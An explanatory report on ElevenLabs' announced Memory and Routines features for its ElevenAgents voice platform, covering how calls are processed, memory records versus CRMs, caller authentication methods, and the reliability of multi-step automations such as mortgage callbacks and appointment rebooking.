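# Memory and Routines in ElevenLabs voice agents

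## What a voice agent is and what ElevenLabs announced

A voice agent is software that holds spoken conversations, on a company's phone line or a web page, and can use connected tools as it talks to look up an order, book an appointment or pass the call to a person. ElevenLabs, which started out in synthetic speech, sells a platform for building voice agents called ElevenAgents. On 11 November 2026, at its summit in New York, the company announced two additions to the platform, Memory and Routines. Memory is meant to keep a record of returning customers, and Routines is meant to run work around conversations. As of early December 2026, neither appears to be on sale.

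### One turn of a call

An ElevenLabs voice agent has four components, according to *ElevenAgents*, the overview page of the platform's documentation. A speech recognition model turns the caller's words into text. A language model, which the business deploying the agent can choose, reads the text and writes a reply. A speech synthesis model turns the reply into sound. A turn-taking model handles timing. It has to distinguish a caller who has finished speaking from one who has paused to find a card number.

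ElevenLabs' *Unpacking ElevenAgent's Orchestration Engine* describes how these parts fit together. When the agent has to speak, the platform assembles a single request to the language model. The request begins with the system prompt, which contains the business's standing instructions on the agent's task and tone, followed by the call's messages so far, alternating between caller and agent. It also includes any passages the platform has found in the business's documents and a description of every tool the agent may use. The model writes its reply from this text and what it learned in training.

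On the next turn, the platform sends the bundle again with the latest messages added. The model retains nothing about the caller between turns, so it can follow the conversation only if the platform resends it each time.

People notice a silence on the phone very quickly, so the platform predicts when the caller is about to finish speaking and may send a request early. As a result, one turn can produce several requests with the same contents. ElevenLabs says its coordinating software adds less than a tenth of a second of delay.

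If a caller asks where a parcel is, the model doesn't have that information, so it produces a tool call instead of a spoken reply. The tool call contains the name of a tool, such as one that looks up orders, and the order number from the conversation. The platform runs the lookup in the business's system, adds the result to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model. The agent can then tell the caller the parcel's status.

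The business can set when a tool runs. By default it runs immediately, and the agent can fill the gap with a phrase such as "Let me check that for you". For a payment or a transfer, the business can make the tool wait until the agent has finished announcing it, so the caller can object. A third setting runs the tool in the background, which suits sending an email or writing to a log. Tool descriptions take up room in every request, even when the tools aren't used, and a model with many tools is less reliable at calling the right ones in the right order.

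The platform can also copy values from a tool's result into dynamic variables, which are pairs of a name and a value, such as "order status: delayed". The system prompt and later tool calls can then use these values during the call in progress. ElevenLabs describes this as a form of working memory.

Businesses can now replace the chain of separate models with Eleven Realtime, a family of models that ElevenLabs opened to every customer workspace on 2 November 2026. The business picks one model, and ElevenLabs manages speech recognition, language processing and speech generation. The system prompt, tools and documents work as before, so the change makes calls simpler to set up but does not give the agent any knowledge of earlier calls.

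### Why the next call starts from nothing

When the caller hangs up, the list of messages ends, and the next call starts with only the system prompt. An agent that spent ten minutes on someone's billing problem on Monday has no record of it on Tuesday, so the caller has to explain everything again.

This is true of voice agents in general, not only those from ElevenLabs. PolyAI warns in *Agent Memory*, a page of its developer documentation, that without stored memory "every call starts from scratch". Twilio, which sells communications software to businesses, describes sessions without its own memory product in almost the same words.

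To carry information from one call to the next, someone has to store it from the first call and add it to the model's request during the second. ElevenAgents already supports both steps. At the end of a call, the platform can send the transcript to the business through a webhook, an automatic message from one system to another when an event occurs. In a later call, a tool can fetch what the business has kept, or a dynamic variable can insert it into the system prompt. SurrealDB's *ElevenLabs*, an integration guide from a database company, uses a webhook for storage and a tool for recall.

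ElevenLabs offers a limited version of the same technique for agents on web pages. According to the ElevenLabs release notes for early November, a visitor who moves to another page during a voice call can now resume it there if the site's owner has enabled the option. The platform starts a new conversation that continues from the old turns. This helps with an interrupted call but is not much use to someone who calls back three weeks later, because replaying every word of every earlier call would be slow and expensive, and most of it would be irrelevant.

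### Context, transcript, CRM and memory record

A conversation can leave information in four places that are easy to confuse. For example, a woman might call a shop about a late parcel and mention in passing that her doorbell is broken, so the courier will have to knock.

The *context* is everything in the model's request at a given moment: the instructions, the messages so far, and the results of tool calls. Once she mentions the doorbell, it is in the context, and the agent can act on it until the call ends and the context is lost.

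The *transcript* is the written log of the call, including the doorbell. ElevenAgents lets staff search transcripts by keyword or by meaning, and open a particular user's past conversations. These functions help staff, but they don't give the agent any information when the woman calls again.

The *CRM*, or customer relationship management system, is the business's main database of customers, with fields for each customer's name, address and orders. ElevenAgents can already fill in such fields with information from a call. After the call, a language model reads the transcript and picks out the items that the business specified in advance. For example, ElevenLabs describes a sales agent that collects a prospect's details and creates or updates an entry in the CRM. The company advises businesses to describe each item exactly, to ask for one fact at a time and to say what the model should do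 when the answer is unclear. This works well for facts the business expected, but hardly any shop has a field for details about a customer's doorbell.

A *memory record* is the set of facts stored about one caller, taken from conversations. Here it might contain a single line saying that the doorbell is broken and the courier should knock. The record is much shorter than the transcript and less rigid than the CRM, and it is kept so that an agent can use it in a later call.

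The convenience adds two steps that can go wrong. In extraction, a language model picks out facts to store. It has to predict what will matter later, and it can leave out the note about the doorbell or record it incorrectly. In retrieval, the system finds stored facts and gives them to the agent. It can miss the doorbell note when a delivery comes up, or return it a year after she has had the bell repaired. A transcript also contains mistakes, mostly misheard words, but nobody has to decide in advance which of its sentences are worth keeping.

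### The scale of ElevenAgents

ElevenLabs raised its first investment in 2022 at a valuation of $9 million. On 30 September 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that a $300 million purchase of employees' shares had valued it at $22 billion. In late November, Stanciuc (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the company was in early talks to raise funding at a $33 billion valuation and had $700 million in annual recurring revenue.

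Much of the growth comes from selling to large organisations. ElevenLabs (2026) said on 8 September that they account for 55% of revenue, up from 40% a year earlier. Customers for the agents platform include Stripe, Deutsche Telekom, the insurer Admiral and the governments of Ukraine and Greece.

In the September valuation announcement, ElevenLabs also wrote that its agents handle more than 15 million conversations a week, or roughly 1,500 a minute around the clock. This is three times as many as in February. The tasks it lists are typical call-centre work: refunds and exchanges, insurance renewals, phone plan upgrades, healthcare appointments and access to public services. ElevenLabs (2026) gives the same figure in its 2 September announcement of a new chief revenue officer, so the figure is best read as a rounded minimum.

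These are the company's own numbers. ElevenLabs also counts 10 million agents launched, which would work out at about one and a half conversations per agent per week. Big customers must run far more than that through each of their agents, so most of the 10 million are probably experiments or sit idle. The weekly total counts conversations, by chat as well as voice, rather than people, so it doesn't show how many callers come back. That figure would help show how often Memory could be useful.

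### The announcements of 11 November 2026

In *Building the interaction layer for AI*, Murphy (2026) described the summit's announcements on the company blog. Memory will let an agent recognise a returning customer who has authenticated (proved who they are) and recall what that customer said before. After each conversation, the agent will condense what it heard into a structured record, but the CRM will remain the primary customer record.

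Routines will let a business run multi-step tasks before, during and after every conversation, with the tools and systems its staff already use. A Routine could email a report, write to a CRM or start a call.

ElevenLabs also announced an Interaction Engine, which manages interruptions and picks a language model for each part of an exchange, and help for businesses that want to fine-tune language and voice models on their own data. Its other announcements included a partner programme, a marketplace and a product named ElevenAI.

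### Availability

Murphy introduces Memory and Routines in the future tense, among updates "coming to ElevenAgents", but switches to the present tense a few lines into each description. The agent "distills the conversation", and the automation layer "connects to tools and systems". A reader who skims could easily think both features are already in use. The post gives a rough date for fine-tuning, "in the coming months", but none for Memory. Murphy also quotes a keynote remark by Mati Staniszewski, the chief executive, that a good conversation partner remembers what you told them and that agents should do the same, but the remark gives no date either.

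The release notes are a better guide to what customers can use, because they list even individual bug fixes and new commands for developers. The 9 November entry doesn't mention Memory or Routines, and the documentation overview had no section on either as of 5 November, but this proves little because both predate the 11 November summit. The later entries are stronger evidence. The 16 November entry has a single item, about time limits on requests to the platform. *Eleven Labs Release Notes* (2026), from Releasebot, a service that collects such notes, has headlines for 17 November on building tools in code, cheaper speech recognition, a check for audio watermarks and more ways to build agents from outside software. Another entry leads with ElevenLabs' *Swift SDK v4*, a kit for putting agents into Apple apps, and a way to define whole agents in code.

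ElevenLabs lists many small changes below the headlines in its notes, but it would be strange to put two features there that the chief executive presented on stage. The company put Eleven Realtime at the top of its notes on 19 October, when the gradual rollout began, and gave it a headline again two weeks later, when every workspace had access. If Memory or Routines had started a similar rollout in November, it would probably have had a headline too. A private trial with a few chosen customers might not appear in the notes at all, and nothing rules one out.

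Press coverage since the summit has not filled the gap. Stanciuc's report is about the funding talks. *AI agent orchestration gets a voice with IBM and ElevenLabs* (Anthony, 2026), published on 3 December, reports on an interview with Ashley Kramer, the chief revenue officer. She talked about shorter delays, support for more than 90 languages, agents that respond with empathy to upset callers, and a partnership with IBM.

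As of 5 December 2026, ElevenLabs appears to have published no launch date, price or technical documentation for Memory or Routines, and appears not to have said which customers will get them first. Enterprise customers may well get access before others, since the company already reserves some functions for them, including a recent one that detects background voices on a call. The price is harder to predict. ElevenLabs charges for the language model's work when it analyses a finished call, and it might charge for Memory the same way, since distilling every conversation into a record looks like similar work. But it could just as easily charge per customer or include Memory in a plan. For now, a business that wants its ElevenLabs agent to remember a returning caller has to store and reload the caller's information itself.

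## Memory and the phone customer who moves house

Murphy explains Memory mainly through the example of a phone customer who "mentioned he was moving in March". When he calls in April, the agent asks whether he would like to transfer his service to the new address, then retires the old address. A phone company is a realistic setting, since ElevenLabs says four of the world's ten largest telecoms use its technology in daily operations. But Murphy gives the example only one sentence, so readers have to piece together how it would work from ElevenLabs' existing documentation and from similar products.

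### From the March call to the April call

In this sentence, March could be the month he moved or the month he mentioned the move. If he moved in March, the company is still providing service in April to a home he has left. If he only mentioned it in March, he may still live at the old address in April, and an agent that switches to the new address too early could send his replacement router to an empty flat. A one-line note in a memory record could easily have the same ambiguity, so the record needs separate dates for the remark and the move.

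Suppose the customer calls on 10 March about a bill. He mentions that he is moving to 14 Mill Lane on 28 March and that he can only talk after 5 pm.

The company has to know who the customer is before the agent can remember anything about him. Murphy mentions only recognising "a returning authenticated customer", but authentication matters just as much on the first call. If the March caller isn't the account holder, the agent saves the note about the move in someone else's record, where it stays.

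After the customer hangs up, the agent condenses the conversation into what Murphy calls a structured record. Memory is meant to capture details the business didn't think to ask for, so the record needs either broad headings, such as plans and preferences, or space for free text.

When he calls again on 9 April, the platform has to add the record to the request it sends to the language model. ElevenLabs' *Personalization* describes an existing way for ElevenAgents to load information about a caller. When a call comes in, the platform sends the caller's number, the number he dialled and an ID for the conversation to the business's server, which replies with values for the prompt. The reply can be as large as 256 KB, hundreds of times the size of this record. A failed or slow reply can prevent the conversation from starting. Memory may well load the record from ElevenLabs' own storage instead,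 but Murphy doesn't describe this step.

The agent now has the note, and if the request also includes today's date, the model can work out that the customer has probably moved. The agent then asks about the transfer. If he says yes, the transfer itself might involve a new order, a new billing address and an engineer's visit. The agent would need ordinary tool calls to arrange these, because a memory record is only text.

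Finally, the agent retires the old address. Murphy doesn't define "retires", which could mean deleting the address or marking it as out of date. *Agent memory on Elasticsearch* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a memory system with a similar step, called supersession, in which a newer fact replaces an older one. Marking the address would help the phone company if a final bill for the old flat turned up in May, because the agent could still tell what the bill referred to.

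The record might look like this after each call. The fields and details are only an illustration, because ElevenLabs has published no schema.

| Field | After the call on 10 March | After the call on 9 April |
|---|---|---|
| Planned move | 28 March (mentioned 10 March) | Completed (confirmed 9 April) |
| New address | 14 Mill Lane, unconfirmed | 14 Mill Lane, confirmed; transfer requested |
| Old address | 3 Station Road, current | 3 Station Road, retired 9 April |
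| Best time to talk | After 5 pm | After 5 pm |

### When Memory and the CRM disagree

The CRM is still the primary record, and Memory stores the details "that never had a field". Murphy lists preferences, constraints and upcoming occasions, and gives the example of a customer who prefers Spanish and can only talk after 5 pm.

The house move doesn't fit this division neatly. A phone company's CRM certainly has a field for the customer's address, but it probably lacks one for an address that will become correct on 28 March. Memory can hold the plan until the April call, but once he confirms the move, the new address belongs in the CRM. If the agent marks the old address as out of date only in its own record, the billing system will keep using Station Road while the agent treats the matter as settled.

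The CRM and the memory record can also disagree before he calls. If he changed his address on the company's website on 2 April, the CRM now has Mill Lane, but the memory record still lists the move as planned. An agent that reads only the memory record will offer a transfer he has already arranged. Checking the CRM before asking would prevent this minor annoyance.

If he has told nobody except the agent, the CRM has Station Road and the memory record has Mill Lane, so the CRM, the primary record, is wrong. An agent that always preferred the CRM would ignore the only correct information the company has, and Memory would fail in the case ElevenLabs used to advertise it. But if the agent always preferred Memory, a passing remark would be enough to redirect somebody's post. The agent should probably treat a note in Memory as a reason to ask the caller, and change the CRM only on the basis of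 the caller's answer. Murphy's example follows that order. It is unclear whether ElevenLabs will enforce it or leave it to each business's instructions.

The agent can be bolder with preferences, because a mistake takes only one sentence to correct. If the CRM has listed the customer's language as English since he signed up, but he later asked for Spanish, the agent should speak Spanish without asking first.

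### Cancelled plans, jokes and other people's moves

If the sale of the new flat collapsed on 25 March, the customer had no reason to tell his phone company, and the record would still list the move in April. Because the agent asks about the move, this leads only to an awkward question. It would be much worse if the company had set up an automation, perhaps with Routines, to transfer the service on the moving date, and he came home to a dead line.

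Supersession doesn't help here, because a cancelled plan may never produce a newer fact. Schwartz's design also includes decay, the gradual fading of older memories. Decay would eventually remove the memory of a cancelled move, but it could also remove the memory of a move that is about to happen. A remark in January about a move in June is five months old just when it becomes useful. It would make more sense to start the decay from the date of the move than from the date of the remark. According to Unless' *Living Memory*, a help page for another customer-service agent, the business sets how long memories last and which fields they contain. ElevenLabs hasn't said whether its customers will get similar controls.

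A current language model would probably recognise that "If you put my bill up again I'm moving to the moon" is a joke and not a change of address. Ordinary remarks that leave unclear who is moving are harder. A caller who says "we're moving her in March" may mean his mother, and a note that reads "moving in March" leaves her out. A woman may ring about an account in her husband's name and talk about her own plans. The transcript keeps the wording, so a person could check later what the caller meant, but an agent taking a call in April may see only the note.

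One remedy is to have staff check the notes. According to Odin AI's *Memory Settings*, staff who use that company's agents can see a proposed memory beside the message that prompted it, with a confidence score, and approve or reject it. This could catch the mother's move. But few businesses will pay people to read a note from every call. It would be cheaper for the agent to ask during the call: "Shall I make a note that you're moving on the 28th?" In Murphy's description, the agent distils the conversation after the call, when the caller can no longer correct anything.

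### Opening the right person's record

Even an accurate record is harmful if the agent opens it for the wrong person. An agent with Memory volunteers information that an impostor would otherwise have to know to ask for. If a former partner calls from the subscriber's old home phone and the agent offers to transfer the service to the new address, the former partner learns that the subscriber has moved, and perhaps where. Anything the former partner says may also go into the record, and the agent could act on it weeks later when the real subscriber calls.

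Rare mistakes would add up at ElevenLabs' scale. If Memory ran on all of the 15 million weekly conversations and opened the wrong record once in 100,000, it would do so 150 times a week. Both assumptions are illustrative, and many of those conversations involve no returning customer.

ElevenAgents doesn't currently establish who a caller is. ElevenLabs' *Users* explains that the platform identifies each person by a user ID, which the business passes when a conversation starts. One page lists everyone who has talked to the agents in a company's workspace. If the business passes the wrong ID, the conversation is recorded under the wrong person.

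The business therefore has to build the check. ElevenLabs' *Designing secure caller authentication for voice agents* describes several methods, none of which the platform supports natively. Its main rule is that the language model must never decide whether a caller has passed. Instead, a tool compares the caller's answer with the business's database and returns success or failure. A caller might persuade a model to let them through, but can't change the result of a database lookup by talking. Only success sends the call to a separate sub-agent that has access to account data.

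Bland, a rival platform, has already built this in. Its *Persona Authentication* (2026) describes a feature from April that can text the caller a code or ask identity questions. The business chooses which tools stay locked until the caller passes, how many attempts the caller gets, and what happens after the last one.

ElevenLabs' *Twilio personalization* describes how, on calls that arrive through Twilio, the platform fetches the customer's details while the caller is still hearing the connection sound. The sample reply puts a bank balance of $100 into the system prompt. At that moment the platform has the caller's phone number but has had no chance to ask for a PIN. If someone else is calling from a shared phone, the model already has the customer's balance in its context, and only its instructions keep it from reading the figure out. A business that loads a memory record this way would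 run the same risk with the new address, so it would be safer to load the record after the caller has passed the check.

### Phone number, PIN, account login and voice

The phone number is the most convenient check because the caller doesn't have to do anything. The platform receives the number automatically, and a tool can compare it with the one on file. But a whole family may share one number, and callers can fake their number. ElevenLabs advises businesses to get the customer's agreement in advance or to combine the number with another check.

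The strength of this check also depends on how the call arrives. Campbell's *Layered caller verification for LiveKit SIP calls* (2026) recommends checks at the trunk (the link that brings phone calls into the software), at the rule that routes each call, and at the agent itself. If a business accepts calls over a link it has no reason to trust, the caller's number proves very little about who is calling.

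The field that normally contains the caller's number can also lead to the wrong record. On WhatsApp, it contains a WhatsApp user ID, so a customer who phones and later sends a message could end up with two partial records unless the business links them. On outbound calls, it contains the company's own number, so a lookup that doesn't account for this would search for the company instead of the customer.

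PINs, dates of birth and postcodes all test what the caller knows. ElevenLabs suggests that an agent can choose questions at random and require, for example, three correct answers. This stops a stranger with a faked number, but a former partner may know every answer. A PIN is better than a date of birth because the subscriber can change it. A postcode question is particularly bad for someone who has just moved, because he may give the new postcode and fail a check on his own account.

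A one-time code tests whether the caller has the customer's phone or can read the customer's email. The business's server sends the code, the caller reads it aloud, and the server checks that it matches and hasn't been used before. ElevenLabs recommends that codes expire after three to five minutes and that businesses limit the number of attempts. A texted code defeats a faked caller ID, since the text goes to the real phone. It does much less against someone holding that phone, because both the number and the code will match. For a shared phone, adding a PIN or sending the code by email would be better.

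A company can verify customers before the call by having them log in to its app or website and start the conversation there. *The challenge of voice authentication*, by Decagon, another seller of customer-service agents, ranks this arrangement as both the strongest and the smoothest. In ElevenAgents, the website passes the customer's details to the agent as dynamic variables. Visitors can alter the user ID that a web page sends from their browser, so the business's server should also check a session token from the login. This arrangement doesn't cover the many people who will still dial the number on their bill.

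Voice recognition compares the caller's speech with a stored voiceprint. It suits shared phones because it can tell members of a household apart. NICE CXone, which sells call-centre software, says in *Voice Biometrics for Live Agents* that a service needs only 0.5 to 3 seconds of ordinary speech to verify a caller's identity. But the customer has to enrol first, and NICE CXone's *Voice Biometrics for IVRs and Virtual Agents* requires the automated agent to get permission and ask identity questions before it creates the first voiceprint. An impostor who can answer those questions could enrol their own voice and pass later voice checks easily.

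Cloned voices make a voiceprint even weaker, and ElevenLabs is one of the companies improving the clones. Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026), in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*, advertised "more authentic, consistent voice cloning" in September, and by early November every ElevenLabs workspace could train its professional voice clones on the new model. These improvements make voice a poor choice as the only check, though they don't show how often a clone gets past a voiceprint check.

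ElevenLabs blocks some clones that match protected voices, according to its release notes, but an ordinary phone subscriber's voice is unlikely to be protected. On 17 November, according to Releasebot, the company also released a test version of a tool that checks uploaded audio files for an ElevenLabs watermark. Because it needs an uploaded file, the tool looks more useful for investigating a recorded call than for stopping one in progress. It also doesn't check for clones made with other companies' software. ElevenLabs' own authentication guide doesn't include voice recognition among its methods.

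For the April call, the company could use the phone number to guess the account, then ask for a code before loading the record. SimbaVoice's *How AI Support Agents Should Handle Account Verification* bases the level of verification on the request. A matching name is enough for order status, a change of address requires a name and a code, and account deletion goes to a human. By that standard, the subscriber would need a code to transfer his service anyway, so Memory doesn't add a check.

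Reading out a code is much less worthwhile when the agent only needs to remember a small preference. A caller who wants Spanish can ask for it in less time. Memory would be more useful if the agent could load harmless notes from the phone number alone and require the code only for sensitive ones. Murphy doesn't mention any such levels.

### What ElevenLabs has not said

The announcement leaves open several questions that a phone company would need to settle before using Memory:

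- How will a caller count as authenticated? Memory might accept whatever user ID the business passes, or ElevenLabs might add its own checks, as Bland has done. If it accepts the ID alone, the word "authenticated" will mean something different at every business.
- Will agents share a record? The subscriber might mention his move to a support agent and then call the sales line. Oracle's *Long-Term Memory Support for Agents* describes a split arrangement, in which agents share a user's preferences but not their memories of past conversations. Cloudflare's *Agent Memory* offers separate profiles for users, agents and teams. ElevenLabs already lists users across a whole workspace, so sharing looks technically feasible, but a remark to a debt-collection agent may not belong in a sales call.
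- Who can view and correct the record? Staff can already open a user's past conversations, but Murphy doesn't mention a screen for memory records. Nor is there any word on whether the subscriber himself could ask the agent what it has stored about him and have it remove his mother's move.
- Will the business control what the agent stores? A phone company may want house moves and preferred calling times but no remarks about illness or divorce, which also come up when people explain why they are moving.
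- Which record wins in a conflict, and does Memory update itself when a member of staff edits the CRM? Without such an update, an employee could correct the address in April and the agent could ask about the old one again in May.

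## Routines for a mortgage application and a cancelled appointment

After an agent notes that a customer is moving, his phone line still has to be transferred. Murphy points out that most follow-up work happens after a support call has ended, often through people and tools that took no part in the call. Routines are meant to automate this work from inside ElevenAgents by emailing a report, writing to a CRM or starting another call.

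Murphy gives three examples of what a Routine could do: pre-screen a mortgage applicant and call back within minutes, remind patients before a visit, or offer a cancelled slot to someone on the waiting list. Each example takes up only part of a sentence, and ElevenLabs doesn't appear to have published the steps behind any of them, so the times, names and rules in the two worked examples here are illustrative.

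### What starts a Routine

An automation can start in response to an event or at a set time. Murphy's phrase "before, during, and after every conversation" suggests events, such as a call arriving or ending. ElevenAgents already has some event triggers, which include Salesforce support cases and Gmail messages, according to ElevenLabs' November release notes.

A reminder at noon on the day before a visit needs a time-based trigger, because nothing else happens then to set it off. Either Routines will have a timer, or the clinic's calendar will have to send an event at the right moment. In both cases, the reminder would go out once, at a time counted back from the appointment. Recurring schedules, such as a report every Monday at nine, are a separate function that ElevenLabs doesn't appear to have confirmed. A business might well want the emailed report weekly, but Murphy could equally mean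 a summary after each call.

Schedules would be useful even for work that normally starts with an event. If the clinic's calendar doesn't send an event for a cancellation, the Routine never starts, and there is no failed step for anyone to notice. A Routine scheduled to check the calendar every ten minutes would still find the empty slot.

### The mortgage callback

A woman who earns £52,000 a year fills in a mortgage application on a lender's website. She wants to borrow £210,000 towards a £240,000 flat. The lender sends applicants to an adviser if the loan is no more than 4.5 times their income and no more than 90% of the price. Her loan is about 4.04 times her income and 87.5% of the price, so she meets both limits.

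| Trigger | Condition | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form arrives | The form is complete, and she has no open application | Create an application in the CRM | Application 5512 exists |
| The application exists | The loan is within both limits | Mark it ready for a call | She passes the pre-screen |
| The application is ready | She has agreed to automated calls, and it is within calling hours | Start a call at 10:05 | She answers |
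| She picks a time | The adviser is free | Book Thursday at 2 pm | The calendar confirms |
| The call ends | The calendar shows the booking | Write her answers to the CRM | The application is up to date |
| The CRM confirms the update | An adviser is assigned | Email the adviser a summary | The adviser can prepare |

The pre-screen in the second row consists of two divisions and two comparisons. Ordinary code gets these right every time, so there is no reason to use a language model for them. The call needs a language model because the applicant may ask what a fixed rate is or mention that she changes jobs next month.

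Murphy may intend a different order, in which the agent pre-screens the applicant in a first conversation and the callback comes later. The agent would then get the figures from speech. If the software transcribes "fifty thousand" as "fifteen thousand", a £210,000 loan becomes 14 times the applicant's income instead of 4.2, and he fails a test he should have passed. The agent should read the figures back to him before using them.

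The callback also has to allow for what the applicant does before it happens. She may spot a typing error and send the form again at 10:04, which would start a second Routine and a second call. The check for an open application prevents this if the first Routine has already created one. She may also ring the lender herself, so the Routine should check the CRM again just before dialling. If she doesn't answer, it could try again after twenty minutes and once more in the evening, then send an email and stop.

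A lender can already build much of this sequence with its own software. In November, ElevenLabs added a tool that lets an outside AI system place a single call from the business's number, pass in details such as the applicant's name and get back an ID for the conversation. The lender would have to handle the rest, including the waiting, checks and retries. Routines would presumably move that work into ElevenAgents.

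### Procedures, workflows and batch calls

ElevenAgents already has three features that overlap with parts of the mortgage example.

| Feature | What starts it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | A particular task comes up in a conversation | Instructions for that task |
| Workflow | A conversation begins | The path through that conversation |
| Batch calling | The business submits a list of people to call | Many outbound calls |
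| Routine (announced) | An event before, during or after a conversation | Work across several systems, and possibly several calls |

A Procedure could handle the questions the agent asks the applicant. ElevenLabs' *Introducing Procedures in ElevenAgents* (June 2026) lists loan application intake among the uses, along with patient intake before an appointment. The company first released Procedures as an early test version and made them generally available in August.

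ElevenLabs' *Procedures* describes two types of Procedure. A free-form Procedure is written in ordinary language, and the agent can adapt the wording and the order. A structured Procedure is a list of steps that the agent runs in the same order every time. ElevenLabs' *Structured procedures* recommends the structured type for verifying a caller's identity, escalating a ticket or taking a payment.

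Routines could use Procedures. When an outside system starts a conversation, it can name up to five Procedures for the agent to follow from the first turn. The subject of a mortgage call is known in advance, so the Routine could load the loan Procedure before the applicant speaks, and the agent would reply sooner. Only free-form Procedures can start this way, so a lender that wants fixed steps could begin with a short free-form Procedure that hands over to a structured one.

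A workflow gives the business more control over the path of a call. ElevenLabs' *Workflows* describes a graph in which each node performs an action, such as speaking a message, running a tool or transferring the caller to a person. The lines between nodes carry conditions, which a language model can judge during the call. A tool node always runs its tool, whereas an agent that only has access to a tool may not use it. The node also has separate exits for success and failure, so the agent can take one path if a calendar booking succeeds and another if it fails. But a workflow runs only within a conversation, so it can't wait until Thursday to check whether the applicant turned up.

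Batch calling starts many calls from a spreadsheet. ElevenLabs' *Batch calling* explains that each column can hold a detail for the agent to use, such as the person's name, and that a batch can go out immediately or at a chosen time. Giacco, in *Introducing batch calling for ElevenLabs Conversational AI*, suggests using it for alerts, surveys and personalised messages. These uses suit a list the business has drawn up in advance. A mortgage callback concerns one applicant, and the lender doesn't know at 10:00 that she will need a call at 10:05.

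ElevenLabs also launched Campaign Manager, a tool for outbound calling, on 9 November 2026, two days before it announced Routines. Since a Routine will be able to start calls, the two may overlap. A clinic with 2,000 reminders to make could plausibly use batch calling, Campaign Manager or a Routine, and it isn't yet clear which ElevenLabs would recommend.

### Two patients and one appointment

At 4 pm on Tuesday, a patient cancels a clinic appointment for 9:30 on Thursday morning. The cancellation is the trigger. The condition is that the waiting list contains people who want an earlier visit, the action is to call them, and the result should be one new booking. Amira and Ben are at the top of the list. To fill the slot quickly, the clinic has the Routine call both at once:

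- At 4:02:10, the agent talking to Ben looks up the slot and finds it free.
- At 4:02:12, the agent talking to Amira looks it up and also finds it free.
- At 4:02:30, Ben says yes, and the agent books him in.
- At 4:02:34, Amira says yes, and the agent books her in, relying on a lookup that is now 22 seconds old.

Depending on the calendar, Amira's name either replaces Ben's or appears beside it. Both patients have heard that the appointment is theirs, and both will arrive on Thursday. Every lookup returned the correct answer and every booking went through, but a slot can be taken between the lookup and the booking. That delay is unusually long with a voice agent because the patient has to think and reply before the agent books.

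The essential fix is to make the calendar accept a booking only if the slot is still empty, and to have it check and book in a single operation that no other request can interrupt. Ben's booking then succeeds and Amira's fails. The agent must wait for the calendar's response before it tells a caller that the appointment is booked. The success and failure exits of a workflow's tool node are well suited to this.

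This prevents the double booking, but Amira has still accepted an appointment that is no longer available. To avoid this, the Routine could place a five-minute hold on the slot in her name before calling her, and call Ben only if she declines or the hold runs out. ElevenLabs' sample settings for batch calls use a ringing time of 60 seconds, which would leave four minutes to talk. With five-minute holds, the clinic can try at least twelve patients an hour. That is plenty for a slot two days away, but slow for one that opens up forty minutes before the appointment.

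Holds create a smaller version of the same problem. If Amira goes to find her diary and says yes after five minutes and twenty seconds, the slot may already be on hold for Ben. The calendar therefore has to check that the hold is still hers when the agent books the slot. Alternatively, the Routine could extend the hold while she is on the line.

The clinic also needs limits on retries. It might call each patient no more than twice about a slot, stop at 8 pm and leave any unfilled slot for the receptionist in the morning. ElevenAgents' Gmail triggers similarly set aside email threads that keep failing. The limits should apply to each patient as well as each slot, because three cancellations in one afternoon could otherwise mean six calls to Ben.

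Some duplicates come from the software. Since 26 November, ElevenLabs has enforced time limits on requests to the ElevenAgents API, which other software uses to control the platform. A request may return a timeout error when the system is slow, and the company suggests retrying after a longer pause each time. But a timeout shows only that no answer came back in time. If the request was to call Amira, her phone may already be ringing, and a second request would call her again.

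The usual protection is to give the request an ID, such as "Thursday 9:30, Amira, first offer", and send the same ID with every retry. A system that has already handled that ID returns the earlier result instead of repeating the action. In November, ElevenLabs fixed duplicates in its own products, where webhook retries could deliver the same job twice and WhatsApp messages got a second reply when WhatsApp delivered them again. It hasn't said whether Routines will attach such IDs automatically.

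Amira probably already has a later appointment, since she is waiting for an earlier one. When she takes the Thursday slot, her old slot becomes free, which counts as another cancellation and starts the Routine again. This is good for the clinic because one cancellation can bring several patients forward. The order of the steps matters, though, because if the Routine releases her old appointment first and the new booking then fails, she has no appointment.

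### Six steps at 98%

The mortgage Routine has six actions. If, for illustration, each works 98% of the time and failures are independent, all six work 0.98⁶ of the time, or about 89%. Out of 1,000 applicants, roughly 114 would run into at least one failure, even though each action looks dependable on its own. For the whole sequence to work 99% of the time, each action would have to work about 99.83% of the time.

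Failures often aren't independent. If the CRM is down, creating the application and updating it will probably both fail for the same applicant, so the failures affect fewer people. If each step succeeds for 98% of applicants, the whole Routine could succeed for as few as 88% of them, if every failure affects a different person, or as many as 98%, if the same people are affected at every step.

Retries help a lot with outages. If a second attempt also has a 98% chance of working, each step succeeds 99.96% of the time and the sequence about 99.8%. For this to work, the Routine must notice the failure and the step must be safe to repeat. A CRM that is down returns an error, but one that accepts £15,000 as the income of someone who earns £50,000 returns a success, and the Routine carries on.

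Some failures depend on timing. According to ElevenLabs, if a business has set a tool to wait until the agent finishes its announcement, the platform skips the tool when the caller hangs up before then. If the lender's booking tool works this way, an applicant who hears "I'm booking you in for Thursday at two" and hangs up may have no appointment, although the transcript would suggest that she does. A Routine could catch this after the call by comparing the transcript with the calendar, and then make the missing booking or call her back.

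In a long conversation, the agent can lose the instructions of an older free-form Procedure, because it keeps only the five most recently started Procedures in its context. ElevenLabs advises businesses to keep Procedures focused, and to use structured ones when skipping or reordering a step would cause serious harm. That advice is sensible for an identity check or a payment, but it also implies that a free-form Procedure can't be relied on to run every step in order.

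ElevenLabs doesn't appear to have published a completion rate for Routines. The share of successful calls would overstate it, because a call can go well and the CRM update after it can still fail. A better test would run the same case many times and check the calendar, the CRM and the adviser's inbox after each run. An agent that handles a case correctly 90% of the time has a 43% chance of getting it right eight times in a row, and a busy lender will see the same kind of case far more than eight times.

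### Actions that need a person's approval

Most of the actions in the two examples can run without anyone's approval. If the summary to the adviser contains a mistake, the adviser can ask the applicant about it on Thursday. A wrong CRM entry is easy to reverse if the system keeps the old value.

If staff had to approve each call about the cancelled appointment, the Routine would save no time, because the receptionist could ring the patients just as quickly. It makes more sense for staff to approve the rules in advance: who is on the list, in what order, and how often the Routine may call them. If some patients need to be seen urgently, a clinician should set that order. A voice agent shouldn't base it on how worried someone sounds on the phone.

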